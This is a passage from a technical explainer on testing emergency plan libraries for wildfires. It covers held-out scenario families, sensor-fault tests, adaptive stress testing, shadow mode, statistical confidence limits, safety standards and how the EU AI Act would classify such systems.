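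Testers can also start from recorded data and then change the course of events. *An Adaptive Testing Approach Based on Field Data* (2025) describes AdapTA, a method for testing networks of body sensors that monitor patients. It simulates a patient using clinical data and adjusts the test as it runs, based on how the monitoring system responds. AdapTA exposed several previously unknown failures. It was more effective than a non-adaptive version, especially when it focused on moments when the patient was in critical condition. A fire service could similarly start from records of a real fire and vary the wind around the moment when commanders had to choose between attack and evacuation.

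### Withholding whole families of scenarios

Machine-learning researchers often test a system on a random share of their data that they kept out of training. For a scenario library, this makes the results look too good. Suppose 50 of a library's 1,000 scenarios are wind-driven fires in towns. If engineers withhold a random tenth of the library, about five of those fires go into the test and 45 stay behind. Each test fire then still has close matches in the library, perhaps in the same town with a wind 5 km/h weaker, so the test only measures how well the system handles small gaps. To find out what it does when a whole kind of fire is missing, engineers have to withhold all 50.

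Two experiments described earlier show how large the difference can be. Sinha and colleagues' image check raised far more false alarms once they removed the test routes from the stored images. In Sultimov and colleagues' evacuation experiment, moving the fire to the other side of town cut the learned policy's success rate by more than 25 percentage points, but cut the share of evacuees who escaped without guidance by only about three. A random split would have put fires on both sides of town in the training set and hidden most of the drop.

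When engineers withhold a family of scenarios, they also have to recompute the scales, the similarity thresholds and any embeddings without it, because these can still contain information about those scenarios. A threshold tuned on wind-driven urban fires would make the system better at rejecting those fires than at rejecting a truly new kind of fire.

The withheld family should consist of fires that need similar plans, whatever their labels. If the library files some wind-driven urban fires under "grass fire" because they started in a field, those have to be withheld too. The test can also usefully withhold fires that combine two conditions, such as a strong wind and half the usual crews, while keeping fires that have only one of the two.

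Engineers can withhold only families that somebody has already thought of, so a real surprise may be stranger than any of them. Testing several families, some similar to the rest of the library and some very different, at least shows whether the system abstains more often as fires become less familiar.

### Damaging the sensor readings

A good library can still return the wrong plan if the description of the current emergency is wrong. Testers can take a fire that the system handles correctly, corrupt one or more readings, and check whether the system chooses a different plan without giving a warning.

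A missing reading can turn a poor match into a perfect one. In the small library from the earlier example, scenario A (30 km/h wind, 20 firefighters) has a plan to attack and scenario B (55 km/h, 6 firefighters) has a plan to evacuate. The live fire has a wind of 52 km/h and 20 firefighters. With scales of 5 km/h and 20 firefighters, B is closer and the system recommends evacuation. If the wind gauge fails and the software skips the missing value, it compares only the crews, so A has a distance of 0 and the system recommends an attack. A is also closer if the software records the missing wind as zero.

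A safer rule is to repeat the search for every plausible wind speed. In this example, A is closest below about 43 km/h and B is closest above it. Because the choice of plan depends on the missing reading, the system should choose no plan or prompt someone to measure the wind.

Saturated sensors are harder to spot because they give an ordinary-looking number. A gauge that can't read above 60 km/h will report 60 in a 90 km/h wind, and that reading may match a stored scenario exactly. The software should treat it as "60 or more". Many Japanese seismometers saturated in 2011.

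Contradictory readings need their own test. A tester could run the search with each of the two fire-truck counts in Morsali and Khajavi's sample log to see whether the plan changes. The test should also include delayed readings, because they were among the hardest faults to detect in the lunar-lander experiments.

These tests are quick to run because they need no new fire simulations. With 12 readings and four kinds of fault (saturated, missing, contradictory and delayed), there are 48 single faults and 1,056 pairs of faults in different readings. Trying all of them on 100 fires takes about 110,000 searches, or about three hours at a tenth of a second each.

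Such faults are a practical concern for emergency managers. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US Department of Homeland Security, includes missing and degraded data among the problems that AI systems for emergency management must handle. It treats the loss of a whole type of data, which could mean every camera image at once, as a separate problem.

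### Searching for the worst case

In the tests described so far, engineers choose the faults and families, so they may overlook the most harmful combination. Adaptive stress testing searches for it automatically. A second program, often trained by reinforcement learning, controls the environment of the system under test. It receives a reward for making the system fail, but a smaller one if the failure depends on implausible events. Over many simulations, it learns which plausible disturbances cause failures.

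*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) tested a ship's collision-avoidance software with a program that steered other ships by choosing up to five waypoints for each. The program's reward discouraged abrupt turns. It could observe the ships' positions, speeds and some commands, but not the inner workings of the software. After 10 million training steps, it caused a collision in 68 of 100 traffic situations. The average over five training runs was 66.8, and each run took about five and a half days on 64 processor cores.

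The other ships were trying to hit the ship, so the 68 percent figure doesn't estimate how often it would collide in real encounters. The software was also already known to handle several approaching ships poorly, because it dealt with them one at a time. The result shows that the search can exploit a known weakness, but it is weaker evidence that the search could find an unexpected one. The 100 situations were also the ones the program had trained on.

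The most useful result for a plan library came when the researchers changed the software so that the ship avoided others by turning to port instead of starboard. The same testing program then caused only 19 collisions, but much of the apparent improvement arose because the program had not yet been trained on the new behaviour. After further training on both versions, it caused collisions in 55 percent of situations. A developer who only reran the old tests might have concluded that the new version was much safer. Engineers who change a library's scenarios, scales or thresholds therefore have to repeat the search as well as rerun the old test cases.

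A search that finds no failures is weak evidence of safety. In one traffic situation, only one of three training methods found a collision. In two other situations, none of the methods found one, because the other ships were too slow or too badly placed to reach the tested ship.

For a plan library, the search should look for the plausible situation with the highest regret:

$$\max_s\ \big[C(p_{\text{ret}},s)-C(p^*,s)\big]\qquad\text{subject to } \Pr(s)\ge\varepsilon$$

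$C$ is the loss and $p^*$ is the best plan, as in the limit on regret, and $p_{\text{ret}}$ is the plan the system retrieves. The limit $\varepsilon$ excludes situations too unlikely to matter.

Searching for the cases with the greatest damage would work less well. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) explains that as test cases become more critical, fewer policies can handle them safely, until none can. If a fire destroys 500 homes under every possible plan, the regret is zero, and the test can't show whether retrieval chose well.

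Calculating regret takes the most computation, because it requires simulating every candidate plan. Engineers could search with a fast, approximate fire model and confirm the worst cases with a detailed one. Researchers face a similar problem when they test driving software and other decision-making agents. *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation* (2025) notes that tests in natural conditions are costly and cover too few of the critical cases, so many methods design tests around a simplified substitute for the agent. The substitute can differ from the real agent, so the paper proposes adjusting the tests as real results come in.

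The search may also find failures that occur only because of mistakes in the simulator. *Querying Labelled Data with Scenario Programs for Sim-to-Real Validation* (Kim, Shenoy and colleagues, 2021) proposes a way to check for this in the vision systems of driverless cars. Engineers write a formal description of the simulated scene in which the system failed, such as a car 4 to 10 metres ahead and outside an intersection. Software then finds real recordings that fit the description, and engineers test whether the system fails on those too. A fire service could search its records in the same way, but the worst case from a stress test may never have happened. The next best check is then to run that case in a second simulator built on different assumptions.

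### Running beside the existing service

Silent running is the shadow mode planned for Charade, a firefighting planner in France. In this mode, the system receives live data and records its recommendations, but crews never see them.

Silent running measures things that laboratory tests tend to leave out, such as how often readings arrive late, how long the search takes on a busy day and how often the system abstains. It can also show which sensor faults are common, which helps engineers improve their fault tests. The system has to record each recommendation and the data it used before the outcome is known, so that nobody can revise the record later.

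When the system and the commander choose different plans, reviewers have to work out which was better. Because the system's plan has only a simulated outcome to compare with the real outcome of the commander's, reviewers should judge both plans from the information available at the time, without knowing which came from the computer. They should also examine a random sample of cases where the system and the commander agreed, because both may have been wrong.

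Silent running can't show how staff would respond to the recommendations. Testing that requires an experiment like the one Layton and colleagues ran with pilots. Silent running also turns up unfamiliar cases slowly. If a service had 400 incidents a year and 1 percent of them fell outside the library, it would see about four unfamiliar cases annually.

### A protocol for wind-driven urban fires

A withheld-family test for a wildfire library could go as follows:

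1. Define the family in writing, for example as any fire that reaches a built-up area within six hours in winds above 50 km/h.
2. Remove every matching scenario and its plan, and recompute the scales, thresholds and embeddings from what remains.
3. Simulate 200 new fires of this kind, preferably with a different fire model from the one used to build the library.
4. Feed the readings to the system as if each fire were live, with normal delays and errors.
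5. Record when the system abstains, which plan it recommends and how the recommendation changes.
6. Find the best plan for each fire by simulating all the candidates with full knowledge of how the fire develops. The candidates should include the plans removed in step 2.
7. Repeat the test with 200 fires from familiar families as a comparison.

The service has to decide beforehand what counts as a false match. Suppose it counts any recommendation that would result in at least 20 more homes lost than under the best plan. The table gives invented results for the first recommendation in each fire. Regret is the average number of homes lost beyond those lost under the best plan, and after an abstention it is calculated from the fallback's losses.

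| Outcome | Withheld fires | Regret | Familiar fires | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 130 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Recommended a usable plan | 25 | 5 | 186 | 2 |
| False match | 45 | 200 | 4 | 200 |
| All fires | 200 | 59 | 200 | 7 |

The system made a false match in 2 percent of the familiar fires and in 22.5 percent of the withheld ones. A service that tested only with a random split would have found a rate close to 2 percent. The system detected that most of the withheld fires were unusual and abstained in 65 percent of them, but when it did recommend a plan for a withheld fire, the plan was wrong almost two times out of three.

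If the fallback had the same average regret for every kind of fire, using it for all the withheld fires would have reduced average regret from 59 homes to 20. The service would therefore be better off without the library for this family of fires. The library is still better than the fallback for familiar fires, where its average regret is 7 homes.

Engineers can find out what to repair by splitting the regret in two. Let $p_{\text{lib}}$ be the best plan for the fire among those still in the library:

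$$C(p_{\text{ret}},s)-C(p^*,s)=\underbrace{C(p_{\text{ret}},s)-C(p_{\text{lib}},s)}_{\text{wrong choice}}+\underbrace{C(p_{\text{lib}},s)-C(p^*,s)}_{\text{missing plan}}$$

Suppose 300 homes would be lost under the recommended plan, 180 under the best remaining plan and 100 under the best possible plan. The regret is 200 homes, of which 120 come from choosing the wrong plan and 80 from the coverage gap. A better similarity measure could save at most 120 homes, and saving the other 80 would require a new plan.

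The comparison with full knowledge is harsh, because the best plan may depend on a change in the wind that nobody could have predicted. Engineers can also compare the system's choice with the best choice possible from the forecasts at the time. The difference between the two results is the part of the regret that no system could have avoided.

After the test, engineers put the withheld scenarios back, so the result doesn't predict how the finished library will handle wind-driven urban fires. It shows only how the system treats an unfamiliar kind of fire. Engineers can test the finished library with hindcasts of real wind-driven urban fires, such as the 2021 Marshall Fire in Colorado, provided they did not use those fires to build it.

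### How much a clean result proves

If a system has a failure rate of $p$, the chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The upper 95 percent limit is the failure rate at which such a run of luck would happen only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 1,000 tests without a failure, the service can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3 percent.

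That limit applies to the whole mix of incidents in the test. If 1 percent of the 1,000 incidents lie outside the library, only about ten of them test the risk that matters most here. For $n=10$, the exact formula gives a limit of 26 percent. This is consistent with the overall limit because a 26 percent failure rate in 1 percent of incidents adds only 0.26 percentage points to the overall rate. The next table shows how the limit changes with the number of tests and failures.

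| Failures | Limit after 10 tests | Limit after 300 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 39% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 51% | 2.1% |

A service needs about 300 fires outside the library without a failure to bring the limit for such fires down to 1 percent. If such fires make up 1 percent of incidents, the service would have to replay about 30,000 incidents, or run the system silently for about 75 years at 400 incidents a year. Withholding families is much faster because every test fire is then outside the library.

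Simulated fires are rarely independent, however. Suppose the 200 withheld fires come from eight towns, with 25 in each, and the results within a town have a correlation of 0.3. The standard correction for groups of size $m$ with correlation $\rho$ is

$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}=\frac{200}{1+24\times0.3}\approx 24.$$

With no failures, the limit would then be about 12 percent instead of 1.5 percent. Testing in more towns would help more than running more simulations in the same eight, which would help very little.

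The rule also assumes that engineers don't change the system during the test. If they repair each failure and rerun the same fires until all of them pass, zero failures shows only that the repairs worked on those fires. They need to test the repaired system on new fires to estimate its failure rate.

Even 300 independent successes are evidence only about the families of emergencies in the test. The test can't measure how often a real emergency will differ from every family the testers thought to withhold. Good-Turing estimates from real incidents can roughly show how often new kinds of emergency occur, but not how badly the library would respond to them.

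### What safety standards require

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers harm from systems that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, as in the Cruise accident. It divides scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones until they can justify calling the remaining risk acceptable. Adaptive stress testing is well suited to this search because each failure it finds turns an unknown hazard into a known one.

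ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the whole life of an AI component in a road vehicle, including the data used to build it, the evidence for its safety, and monitoring after release.

UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for its intended use. It also requires developers to define indicators that would show when a claim in the safety case is no longer true. For a plan library, the claim might be that fewer than 1 in 100 recommendations are false matches, and the indicator would be the rate of false matches found in regular reviews.

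The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning comes closest to addressing the problem of unfamiliar situations. The agency asks developers to define the conditions in which a system should work, called its operational design domain. The system then has to monitor whether its inputs stay within the expected ranges and distribution, and alert users when they don't. Checking ranges would detect a wind stronger than any in the library, and checking the distribution might detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. Neither check would detect a closed bridge if the inputs don't include bridge closures.

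All four documents deal with vehicles, autonomous products or aircraft, so an emergency service would have to adapt them. None sets a maximum rate of false matches for a plan library. A developer could follow all of them and still not know how often the system would recommend the wrong plan in a situation nobody had imagined.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act imposes duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that dispatch emergency services or set dispatch priorities, and those used as safety components in operating critical infrastructure such as electricity, water and road traffic. As of December 2026, these duties don't yet apply. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, mainly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. For high-risk systems covered through EU product-safety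 law, the duties start on 2 August 2028.

A system can stay on the market without meeting the new duties if its type was lawfully on the market before the deadline and its design does not change significantly. High-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed significantly, according to the legal newsletter datalawgy in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. A public fire service that starts using a plan library in early 2027 could therefore have more than three years before the duties apply.

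A system can be classed as high-risk even if a human makes the final decision. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) give the example of a wildfire system that predicts how a fire will develop and clearly recommends where to send staff. It counts as high-risk even though it only supports the people who decide. Morsali and Khajavi's proposed system, which recommends deployments for a panel to approve, would very probably be classed as high-risk too.

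The guidelines exempt a tool that interprets weather data before a probable emergency and helps set priorities for positioning firefighters, provided that analysts and the commander evaluate and confirm the result. This example is hard to distinguish from the high-risk system, which also helps position resources in advance. The difference seems to be that the high-risk system recommends an allocation, while the exempt tool prepares information for people who then make their own assessment.

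The dispatch category is defined by what a system is for, so it excludes systems that only forecast disasters. If an EU country built a tsunami library like Japan's, which forecasts waves but doesn't dispatch anyone, the library would probably not count as high-risk under this category. Yet errors in a forecast can be as dangerous as errors in a recommended plan. The low forecasts in 2011 may have led people to stay in danger.

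The line between high-risk systems and others is also thin for power grids. *Critical Infrastructure*, a European Commission page of examples, classifies a system as high-risk if it detects anomalies to support decisions about grid stability or shutdown procedures. A system that warns a control centre of a coming outage is not high-risk if it is only one of several precautions and the grid can operate safely without it. A library that recommended emergency shutdown plans would be closer to the first example.

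To be covered by the Act, software must also meet its definition of an AI system, which excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. A library that finds the closest scenario with a fixed formula might therefore not be covered, although it could make the same false matches as one that uses embeddings.

For systems that fall under the high-risk rules, the Act requires testing against measures and probability thresholds the developer set in advance. It also requires resilience to errors and inconsistent inputs, which could include a backup plan, and human oversight that takes account of automation bias. These requirements fit the tests for sensor faults and false matches well. But the Act doesn't specifically require developers to hold out whole families of scenarios for testing, so a developer could split the scenarios at random and report the much lower error rate that results.
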